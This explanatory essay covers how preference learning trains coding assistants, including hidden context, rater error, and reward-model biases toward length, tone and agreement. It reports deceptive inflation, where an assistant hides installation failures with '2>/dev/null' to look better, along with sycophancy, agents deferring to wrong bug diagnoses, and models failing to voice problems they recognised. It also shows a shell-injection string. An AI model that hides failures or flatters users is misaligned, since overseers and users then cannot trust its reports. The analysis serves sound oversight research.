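Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is, which criterion they applied or what mood they were in. In the SQL example, the hidden context is whether the rater knows about injection. The reward model has to give the function a single score, even though experts and non-experts rank it differently.

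Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model then ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is equally likely to be compared, and the reward model can give each response any score.

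The reason is an extension of the balance between upward and downward pushes on a single gap. With many responses, training stops moving a response's score when its predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, match its actual wins. A response with more wins in total therefore ends up with a higher score. (The proof also adds a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

The Borda count always follows the majority when there are two responses, but it can go against the majority when there are three. Suppose we add a Response D that is vulnerable to injection, less tidy than A and tidier than B. Suppose also that 60% of raters are experts who rank the functions B, A, D, that the other 40% look only at tidiness and rank them A, D, B, and that nobody makes careless mistakes.

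| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tidy, injectable | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B: cramped, safe | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| D: less tidy, injectable | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Response B, the safe function, beats both of the others, but the injectable Response A has the highest average win rate and so gets the highest reward. The best-fitting scores predict that A would beat B about 58% of the time, although raters chose it only 40% of the time. A ranks first because it wins so often against D, a function that nobody likes best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. So a majority of experts may be enough when raters compare only A and B, but not when the comparisons include many poor variants.

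The experts could get the result they want by voting dishonestly. If they all chose D over A, A's average would fall to 40% and B would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters under such a system have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Votes also don't measure how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college admissions whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which greatly harms the minority who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out from users' choices which response has the higher average value, however many choices developers collect.

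Even with hidden context, the learned ranking follows each response's average value, under mild conditions, if people's opinions scatter around that average in the same way for every response. This holds for ordinary careless error but not for the database functions, because opinions of the injectable function split between raters who know about the attack and raters who don't, while opinions of the safe one don't.

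To detect such splits, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, with no labels in the training data to show which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When they scored each answer by the very bottom of its predicted range, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

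For code, this could give a few experts' objections more weight, but if every rater misses the injection, there is no disagreement to detect. The comparison with voting is also loose, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a policy can write an enormous variety of responses and changes as developers collect more data.

### When part of the work is out of sight

A rater with enough knowledge can find everything that matters about the two database functions by reading their code. But when an assistant runs commands, the rater can't see some of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this case. In its model, the rater sees only observations, such as a log, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater then compares two runs by the usual Bradley–Terry rule, but using the value each run seems to have under that belief. A rater who reads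 the injectable query without knowing about injection is in much the same position, since safe and unsafe code look equally good. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy whose work looks best to the rater on average.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. The assistant earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. If the CUDA installation fails and the error appears in the log, the assistant loses 5 points. It can also add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages. If it hides a failure this way, it loses 6 points, because the user minds not being told.

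Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the assistant logs errors openly, its average total is half of 11 plus half of −4, or 3.5. If it hides errors, its true average total is half of 11 plus half of −5, or 3.0, so logging them openly is better.

But after a hidden failure, the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had stopped once the drivers were installed, which would be worth 1 point. A rater who considers both explanations equally likely values this log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 for an open failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to average 4.5, so RLHF selects it over honest logging, which averages 3.5.

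A rater's suspicion helps only if it is strong. If the rater believes with probability s that a log like this conceals a failure, its apparent value is 1 − 6s. Hiding errors remains advantageous as long as this value is above −4, which means s is below 5/6, or about 83%.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

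| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value (10% success, 90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Because this installation is so unlikely to work, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But to raters, stopping looks like hiding a failure, so RLHF selects a policy that attempts the installation, fails nine times out of ten and logs every failure so raters can see it.

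Lang and colleagues have names for these two failures. They define overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent value of a run exceeds its true value, and underestimation error as the amount by which it falls short, with zero as the minimum for both. Compared with a truly optimal policy, a policy shows

- **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value;
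- **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value.

Hiding the errors counts as deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5, compared with zero for honest logging. The pointless installation counts as overjustification. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the rater chooses in the way described above. Under these assumptions, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal. This follows because apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The policy that looks optimal has the higher apparent value and the lower true value, so its overestimation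 must be higher, its underestimation lower, or both. They argue that DPO has the same problem, since it learns from the same choices.

The theorem doesn't give the size of either failure, and the experiments behind it are toy simulations with an artificial rater and no language model. In the CUDA simulation, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. Some real experience also supports the assumption that raters choose by what they believe happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an earlier case in which people judging videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes believed the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

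If developers knew what raters believed, they could correct for it in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, and the policy became truly optimal in three of them, though they attributed one of the three to luck. The correction did not help in the CUDA example with even odds, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the command would have discarded errors. The comparisons therefore can't determine how much the user values each way of succeeding, and a reward model can fit all the choices and still assign a high value to success with error messages switched off.

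The 2025 follow-up develops the idea by treating feedback as a judgment of the behaviour that raters believed they saw. It acknowledges that developers can't model these beliefs precisely, because they don't even have an explicit list of the features that raters consider.

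## What can programmers tell when they compare code?

How well preference pairs train a model depends on how often raters notice the difference that matters. The most direct measurement comes from *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, in which researchers at Amazon Web Services built the benchmark CodePrefBench. It has 1,219 pairs of Python programs in which one is objectively better, plus 145 pairs that only record which program developers preferred.

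### Pairs with a known answer

The researchers needed answers that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and they got them differently for each property:

- For correctness (660 pairs), they matched a program written by a person with one from a language model that had failed the tests.
- For efficiency (352 pairs), they took two correct programs and counted how many processor instructions each one needed on a demanding input.
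- For security (207 pairs), they started from code that a static analyser had flagged as vulnerable. (A static analyser looks for known danger signs without running the program.) GPT-4o wrote a repaired version, and the researchers ran the analyser again to confirm the repair.

They left out pairs without a clear winner. They also removed all comments from the code, because comments can make faulty code look right. The AI judges they trained were worse at assessing correctness when the comments stayed in.

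Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair. Two-thirds of the team had computer science degrees, and 95% had programmed for more than two years. A developer spent 7.8 minutes on the average pair and about 26 minutes on the slowest 1%. The three judgments together took an average of 23.4 minutes per pair, which would cost $6.10 at California's minimum wage, surely less than most software developers would accept.

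By majority vote, the developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. The low security score may reflect ties rather than guessing, because a tie earns half a point and a group that called every pair equal would score 50%.

The published results allow us to separate ties from mistakes. Each score comes with a ± figure equal to half the share of ties. For security it is 37.0, so the developers tied on 2 × 37.0 = 74% of pairs, were right on 59.7 − 37.0 = 22.7%, and were wrong on the remaining 3.3%. The same arithmetic gives the first three columns of this table:

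| | Right (derived) | Tied (derived) | Wrong (derived) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% | 59.7% |

The developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program, though they saw no difference in most security pairs. They usually saw a difference in the efficiency pairs, but they picked the slower program in about one pair in five.

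No developer reported low confidence in any category. They reported "very high" confidence in 19.2% of security judgements and only 11.3% of efficiency judgements, although they found the better program three times as often on efficiency. A project that trusted raters who said they were confident would not have noticed the problem with security.

### What these choices would teach a model

When programmers call a tie between two programs that differ in security, the model learns nothing about security from that pair, whether the project drops it or stores it as half a vote for each program. Choosing the slower of two programs is worse, because that label trains the model to favor slower code.

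Developers still made right choices on efficiency about 3.5 times as often as wrong ones, so on average the reward model would learn to favour faster code. The wrong choices, about a fifth of the total, would matter mainly if they were systematic, for instance if developers consistently misjudged one technique. The study's case studies of efficiency concentrate on AI judges, so we can't tell from them whether that happened.

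The ties on security are harmless only if raters can declare them, and Wang and colleagues' form had no tie option. If a project forces a choice on the tied security pairs and raters pick the vulnerable program in a share q of them, the vulnerable program wins 3.3% + 74% × q of all the pairs, which is a majority once q exceeds about 63%. We can't estimate q from CodePrefBench, because the researchers had removed the comments that might have swayed a rater. But developers who can't see a security difference can only choose based on other differences.

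In one comparison, all three developers preferred the program with a security flaw. Both programs looked up a running process by an ID supplied as input. The preferred one used Python's `os.popen`, which passes the whole command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Anyone who enters `$(rm -rf *)` as the ID can make the shell delete files. The other program used `subprocess.run` to call the lookup program directly, which treats the same input as meaningless text.

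Developers also misjudged correctness, mostly by missing details. In a task that involved counting certain lower-case letters, all three overlooked the restriction to lower case. In another, they couldn't tell the correct program from the wrong one because they didn't consider an input of zero, the only case where the wrong program failed.

Some features of the benchmark probably make the developers look better at judging code than they are. In each correctness pair, a person wrote the correct program and a model wrote the wrong one, so style may sometimes have revealed the answer. The programs are also short and self-contained, while real assistants edit code that depends on many other files. The results are majority verdicts, so a single developer would probably do worse on correctness. However, the security answers come from a static analyser, and a developer who calls two programs equally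 safe might sometimes be right, if the flagged function could never receive hostile input.

### How AI judges did on the same pairs

An AI judge is a language model that compares responses in place of a person. The researchers gave several of them the same pairs:

| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
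| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.2% | 79.5% | 71.3% |

The developers judged correctness more accurately than every model, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. All four models in the table judged security more accurately than the developers, even Gemini 1.5 Pro, which rated many pairs equally insecure.

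People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. In a task about building the shortest possible palindrome, two programs differed in one line, which set the direction of a search. The developers consistently chose the right program, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 chose the wrong one and justified it with false claims about what the code did. But the models had no trouble with the lower-case letters that all three developers missed. The researchers think the models focused on one fragment and lost track of the whole function, while people followed the whole function but missed details.

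These models date from 2024, so the 68.9% score is weak evidence of how well a 2026 model can judge correctness. The security benchmark includes only vulnerabilities that a static analyser found by recognising suspicious patterns, such as a call to `exec`. Language models have read many warnings about the same patterns. A missing range check, like the one that only 21% of Braz and colleagues' reviewers found, leaves no such pattern, so a score of 99% on this benchmark doesn't show that a model would catch it.

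Naming the property to look for in the prompt also helped. When the researchers removed that line, the security scores of two judges they had trained fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and from 91.8% to 73.9%. In everyday preference collection, nobody tells raters that a given pair is about security.

### Judging code and answers written by AI

Two older studies looked at people who had to decide whether to believe what an assistant gave them. Both used models that are now several generations old, so the error rates they report are outdated, but their findings about human judgement may hold up better.

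Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of programming tasks and told them the tasks were related to security. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and run their code. On four of the five tasks analyzed, the group with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often.

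One task was to add a name and an age to an SQL table. In the assistant group, 36% wrote a secure solution, compared with 50% in the control group. Another 36% of the assistant group wrote code open to SQL injection, typically because they accepted code from the assistant that pasted values into the query, as Response A does.

The comparison with the control group is uncertain because the study gives conflicting figures for that group. The text reports a share of 7% and a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041), but the breakdown of the answers adds up to 21%, or three people out of 14. With three people, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3, meaning that chance would often produce a difference this large. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for security training, student status and experience, the effect of having the assistant narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical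 significance (p = 0.056). The claim that assistants of that time made people's code less secure is therefore plausible but not firmly established by this experiment.

The findings on confidence matter more for preference data. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated their belief that it was secure at 3.5 on average, and those without it at 2.0. On a task about restricting access to files, people who wrote insecure code also trusted the assistant more, giving it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from people who wrote secure code. If these ratings had been training labels, much of the approval would have come from people who had used the assistant and written insecure code.

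Even careful programmers can submit insecure code. In one case, the assistant wrote code to sign a message, but it failed because an import was missing. The participant fixed the import, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the answer, which was correct but insecure.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied something closer to a preference pair. They put 517 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, checked the answers by hand, and found errors in 52% of them. Among the code errors, 48% were wrong logic and only 2% were wrong syntax, so a compiler would not have rejected most of them.

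They then showed 12 people, 11 of them students, pairs consisting of a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to the same question, in random order and identical formatting. Participants had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions each. They could search the web and run code, and all of them tested code from at least one answer. Even so:

- they failed to recognise wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time;
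- they preferred the ChatGPT answer 35% of the time;
- 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

Although 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong, this doesn't show that they were drawn to wrong answers. Kabir and colleagues picked eight questions, and ChatGPT answered five of them incorrectly. If participants had seen each question equally often and chosen without regard to correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been wrong. With so few participants, 77% isn't clearly different from 63%. The result also gives no sign that participants preferred ChatGPT more often when it was right.

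Across all the pairs, the participants did favour the better source, rating the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21. They tended to miss errors that they could not check quickly, because checking meant running something in a full programming environment or reading long documentation. Half the participants blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it, but with only twelve participants they could not rule one out.

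### Reviewing AI code in 2025 and 2026

Programmers have since had years of practice with assistants, and many now expect mistakes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone has to approve. About 65% said they initially trust an AI-written pull request less than a human one, and 61% said they want more evidence before approving an AI-written one. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written change.

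These are people's descriptions of their own behaviour, though, and people who say they are cautious may still miss errors. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), which Rahman and colleagues summarise, describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Some saw it labelled as a person's work and others as an AI's. The label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

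By contrast, an earlier study by Tang and colleagues found a benefit from labels, according to Rahman and colleagues. In that laboratory study of 28 participants, telling people that a language model had written the code made them put more effort into some kinds of checking and improved their performance. So a warning may help people who are repairing code more than people who only have to accept or reject it, and a rater's task is much closer to accepting or rejecting. The result on complexity is more worrying for preference training, because if it carries over to comparisons, raters' approval becomes less informative as assistants take on harder work.

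Acceptance rates in real projects are harder to interpret. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects on GitHub accepted 83.8% of pull requests written by AI agents and 91.0% of those written by people, and merged most of both kinds without revision. Most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change, rather than flaws in the code. A high acceptance rate could mean that the code was good or that nobody looked closely, and these figures don't distinguish between the two. The same ambiguity would affect a reward model trained on accepted changes.

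### Where there is no fact to get wrong

So far, every disagreement has had a right answer. Many disagreements about code don't, and a preference label looks the same in both cases.

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* isolates the second kind. Each of its 2,944 pairs contains two working solutions to the same Python problem that differ mainly in one property: the number of comments, the division into separate functions, readability, or complexity (how running time and memory use grow with the input). To take part, raters first had to sort eight pairs by such properties without a mistake, which showed that they could see the differences.

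Three raters then judged each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Two raters of the same pair differed by an average of 1.93 points for comments, 1.81 for modularity, 1.67 for complexity and 1.49 for readability. Two people who chose their ratings by rolling a die would differ by an average of 1.94 points. The raters weren't necessarily choosing at random, though, because two camps with firm and opposite views about comments would produce a similar number.

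One pair shows what this looks like. Both programs compute Fibonacci numbers with the same code, but one has a comment above nearly every step. One rater gave it the strongest possible vote and the other two preferred the sparser version. (Both versions crash if someone asks for number 0. The label can't record that, since the flaw is the same on both sides.)

Judging complexity is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of taste. In CodePrefBench, the better program is the one that needs fewer instructions on a given input, and a developer who picks the other is wrong. Experts in the 2026 study disagreed about similar trade-offs for defensible reasons, such as whether they cared about the typical case or the worst one. The developers got 20% of the efficiency pairs "wrong", and some of these might be disagreements of the same kind, although the programs did differ in instruction count.

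Ordinary preference questions mix the two kinds. For the remaining part of CodePrefBench, the developers chose which of two responses they would use. The researchers started with 309 tasks and kept the 145 pairs without conflicting votes. The best AI judge, Mistral Large 2, agreed with the developers on 71.7% of those pairs.

Newer models aren't neutral judges of taste either. In the 2026 study, the researchers asked models to choose between two snippets, then asked again with the order swapped. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini chose the same snippet both times in 63% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 35%. Random choices would give 50%, so Claude was mostly choosing by position. The comparisons had no correct answer, so these results don't measure how well the same models would spot a bug.

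A project that treats disagreement among raters as a sign of bad data will throw out the wrong pairs. Wang and colleagues' two-point limit on how far judgements of a pair can differ would remove the Fibonacci pair, whose raters understood the choice but wanted different things. It would keep the `os.popen` pair if the three developers preferred the dangerous version about equally strongly.

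## Which visible features get rewarded in place of correctness?

The developers who rated code for CodePrefBench couldn't tell which of two programs was better on most security pairs. Raters in that position who must still choose have to go by something else. Researchers have focused on four possibilities: length, formatting (including comments in code), an assertive tone, and agreement with the user. A rater can notice any of these without running or checking anything.

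Even a slight preference for a visible feature such as length can have a large effect. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally correct answers 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the optimal policy favours the longer one by 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.5 and by 55 to 1 at β = 0.05, the value used in most runs of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

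### Length

Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, investigated how the length of a response correlates with its reward in RLHF. Newer results give an idea of how much length can contribute. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, took a model with 7 billion parameters and trained copies of it with DPO, using a different source of preference labels for each copy. They then tested the copies on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. AlpacaEval has a plain win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. These are the results for the starting model and the three label sources that raised the plain win rate most:

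| Source of preference labels | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork-RM | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| RubricRM | 47.0% | 41.3% |
| RightDiff | 47.1% | 42.5% |

Training raised the plain win rate by 11 to 14 points but the length-controlled rate by only 5 to 6, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappears once length is controlled for. This is true even of RightDiff, the researchers' own reward model, which learned to ignore length unless the user asks for it. The requests were general, so the share could be different for code.

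In a coding answer, extra length might be a paragraph that explains each line again, a second version of the function or an example of how to call it, none of which fixes a query that is open to injection. People don't always prefer longer answers, either. In TRACE, a 2026 study, developers preferred shorter explanations than AI judges did.

### Formatting and comments

The RM-Bench benchmark penalises reward models when style sways their choices. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists its results for six conventional reward models, which output only a score. On code, the six chose the better response between 49.3% and 56.9% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8% on RewardBench, a more general test, but only 53.2% on the code in RM-Bench. These low scores don't isolate the effect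 of style, since a reward model that can't understand code would also score near 50%.

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* describes a more direct experiment on comments. The researchers trained two AI judges, with 12 and 7 billion parameters, on pairs of programs without comments, then tested them on pairs with comments. The larger judge's accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and the smaller one's fell from 59.5% to 53.3%. The smaller judge lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Scores on efficiency and security barely changed.

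The researchers suggest that the drop may occur partly because language models favour text written by language models. The judges had also never seen comments in training, which may explain some of the drop. But training on commented code did not reliably help. When the researchers trained and tested with comments, the larger judge scored only 52.1% on correctness. The smaller one improved slightly to 60.5%, but its security score fell from 91.8% to 79.2%.

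This experiment studied models rather than people. The experts in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* disagreed widely about code comments, so whether a project rewards comments depends on whom it hires and on its guidelines.

### Assertive tone and calibration

An assistant that has looked at a crash but not reproduced it could write "The crash comes from the date parser" or "The crash probably comes from the date parser, but I haven't run the tests." The second is more honest about the evidence but sounds less competent.

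Hosking and colleagues (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone by generating outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors, so asking raters to check for mistakes separately doesn't fully remove the effect of tone. Overall preference scores reflected many types of error but underweighted factual accuracy and consistency.

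A preference for firm wording can damage calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A calibrated assistant that says it is 90% sure is right about nine times out of ten. Suppose an assistant's diagnoses are right 70% of the time. Before RLHF, it firmly states 80% of its correct diagnoses and 20% of its wrong ones, and hedges the rest. Its firm diagnoses are therefore right about 90% of the time.

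Suppose raters can't check the diagnosis and choose the firm wording 65% of the time, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of firm wording by (0.65/0.35)², or about 3.4, in both cases. Raters who could check might prefer firm wording 65% of the time for right diagnoses and hedged wording 65% of the time for wrong ones. The table compares the two scenarios, assuming the accuracy of the diagnoses doesn't change.

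| | Before RLHF | Raters can't check | Raters can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses stated firmly | 80% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong diagnoses stated firmly | 20% | 46% | 7% |
| Firm diagnoses that are right | 90% | 82% | 97% |

If raters can't check a diagnosis, hedged answers lose comparisons even when the hedging is warranted, and firm wording becomes a weaker sign that the assistant is right. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy states nearly every diagnosis firmly, and firm statements are right only 70% of the time, the same rate as for all diagnoses. The last column is optimistic because it requires a reward model that can also distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones.

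Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that RLHF may increase assertiveness disproportionately, as this arithmetic would predict. Greater assertiveness is harmless if accuracy rises with it, and an assistant that hedged every answer would also be badly calibrated.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for it in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's published preference dataset. They described each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which response better matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices. The regression is much like the two-weight reward model for comments and safe queries, but with 23 weights.

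The regression used a short list of features that anyone can understand, and it predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in pairs left out of its training data. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. With the other features held constant, matching the user's beliefs made a response more likely to win.

More recent work suggests the effect is real but uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and it was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. The paper also cites a study of four datasets in which preferred responses were only slightly more sycophantic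 than rejected ones.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied when sycophancy appears during training. They used three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3), whose developers had released a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage. In three separate tests, they checked whether each checkpoint abandons a correct answer when the user objects, echoes the user's opinions, or flatters people who ask for personal advice.

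After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the rate at which models abandoned correct answers from 53.4% to 48.0% for SmolLM3 and from 50.9% to 45.1% for Tülu 3, but raised it from 60.5% to 63.8% for OLMo 3.

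OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose most during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, from 81.8% after preference training to 93.5% in the final model. So replacing human preferences with such rewards doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates sycophantic answers from other answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used far more data than preference training. The researchers caution that this measure doesn't prove causation.

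These results are consistent with Sharma and colleagues' findings. RLHF makes the starting model's existing behaviours more or less likely, so a slight preference for agreement may barely change a model that is already very agreeable. But the three models are small, and their developers used DPO or a related method on fixed pairs. A company that trains its model harder to win users' approval could see a larger increase in agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users.

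### When the user is wrong about a bug

Users often tell a coding assistant where they think a bug is, and they are often wrong. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how assistants respond to such advice. It used tasks in which an agent has to fix a real problem in a software project, and the project's own tests determine whether it has succeeded. Another model studied the correct fix and wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as a diagnosis that points to the wrong file. The suggestion was phrased as an opinion ("I think the issue is in..."), not an order.

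The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Verified, original | Verified, wrong suggestion | Pro, original | Pro, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% | 57.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 37.2% |
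| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | 53.8% | 42.8% |

The wrong suggestion lowered the score in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Pro, where the suggestion seems to have prompted useful exploration.

Not all of this is sycophancy, since a person with no wish to please anyone could also waste time on a bad lead. The wrong suggestions on SWE-bench Verified also replaced any suggestions in the original bug report, so agents may have lost some good hints. To check how much the bad advice itself mattered, Wu and colleagues told three Gemini models exactly which suggestion to distrust. On SWE-bench Verified, this eliminated the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro and nearly eliminated it for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Gemini 3.7 Flash still scored 7.9% below its original result. A general warning about misleading advice didn't help Gemini 3.1 Pro on that benchmark.

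An AI judge also examined the agents' written reasoning. When an agent went along with a wrong suggestion, it had usually accepted the suggestion as fact. Agents much less often deferred explicitly to the user's authority. But in simulated customer service conversations, when the Gemini models recognised a problem with the user's request in their reasoning, they failed to say so 23% to 34% of the time, depending on the model.

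Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave models 538 faulty Python programs, each once with a correct diagnosis and once with a confident wrong one. One program called a method named `to_back`, but a typo in the definition had named it `to_backt`. The wrong diagnosis blamed the method that controlled right turns and said how to change it. The model rewrote the right turns and left the typo alone, and the program passed only 5 of its 99 tests.

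GPT-5.3 Codex solved 518 problems with the correct diagnosis and 459 with the wrong one. GLM-5 solved 466 and 302, respectively. These gaps overstate the harm done by the wrong diagnosis, because the correct one also helped the models. But even compared with no diagnosis, the wrong one lowered the results of all three open-weight models.

When Jaiswal and colleagues tested the same models separately on whether the wrong diagnoses were correct, the models mostly classified them as incorrect. This suggests that the models could recognise bad advice and followed it anyway. But the test included only wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have scored just as well. The main experiment also allowed little or no reasoning before the answer. The wrong diagnoses stated explicitly what to change, so some of the failures are ordinary instruction-following.

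Two experiments show the harm an assistant can do by deferring to a mistaken user. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studies coding agents that comply too readily with requests to restructure code, and points out that an agent's response also changes the software itself. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) examines the effect on users. Its researchers instructed an assistant to affirm the beliefs of novices who were debugging machine-learning code, and to supply a wrong method without comment if the novices asked for it. They found that sycophantic assistants mislead novices. Neither experiment compares a model before and after preference training, so neither tests whether RLHF causes this behaviour.

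### When these features deserve credit

Training an assistant to ignore its users would be a mistake. All five models in Jaiswal and colleagues' experiment did best when they had a correct diagnosis to follow, and worse when they had to find the bug themselves. Raters are therefore right to reward agreement when the user is correct.

The other features can be useful too. A longer answer may handle an error that the short one omits, a comment can explain why an odd-looking line is necessary, and a firm statement saves time if the assistant has run the tests. A reward model that penalised length, comments, confidence and agreement everywhere would make different mistakes. It needs to distinguish cases where a feature improves an answer from cases where it merely appears in the preferred one.

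### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Suppose a reward model correctly scores Response B above the other database function, but only because B is shorter. Any accuracy test would count that as correct, but the same rule would make the model score a short function vulnerable to injection above a longer, safe one.

When a reward model outputs only a score, its reasons are hard to inspect. A generative reward model writes an evaluation before giving its verdict. RightDiff, for example, lists the differences between two responses, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, judges both responses by each criterion and picks a winner. But if developers reward such a model only for picking the right winner, it can choose by length and write a plausible justification to fit.

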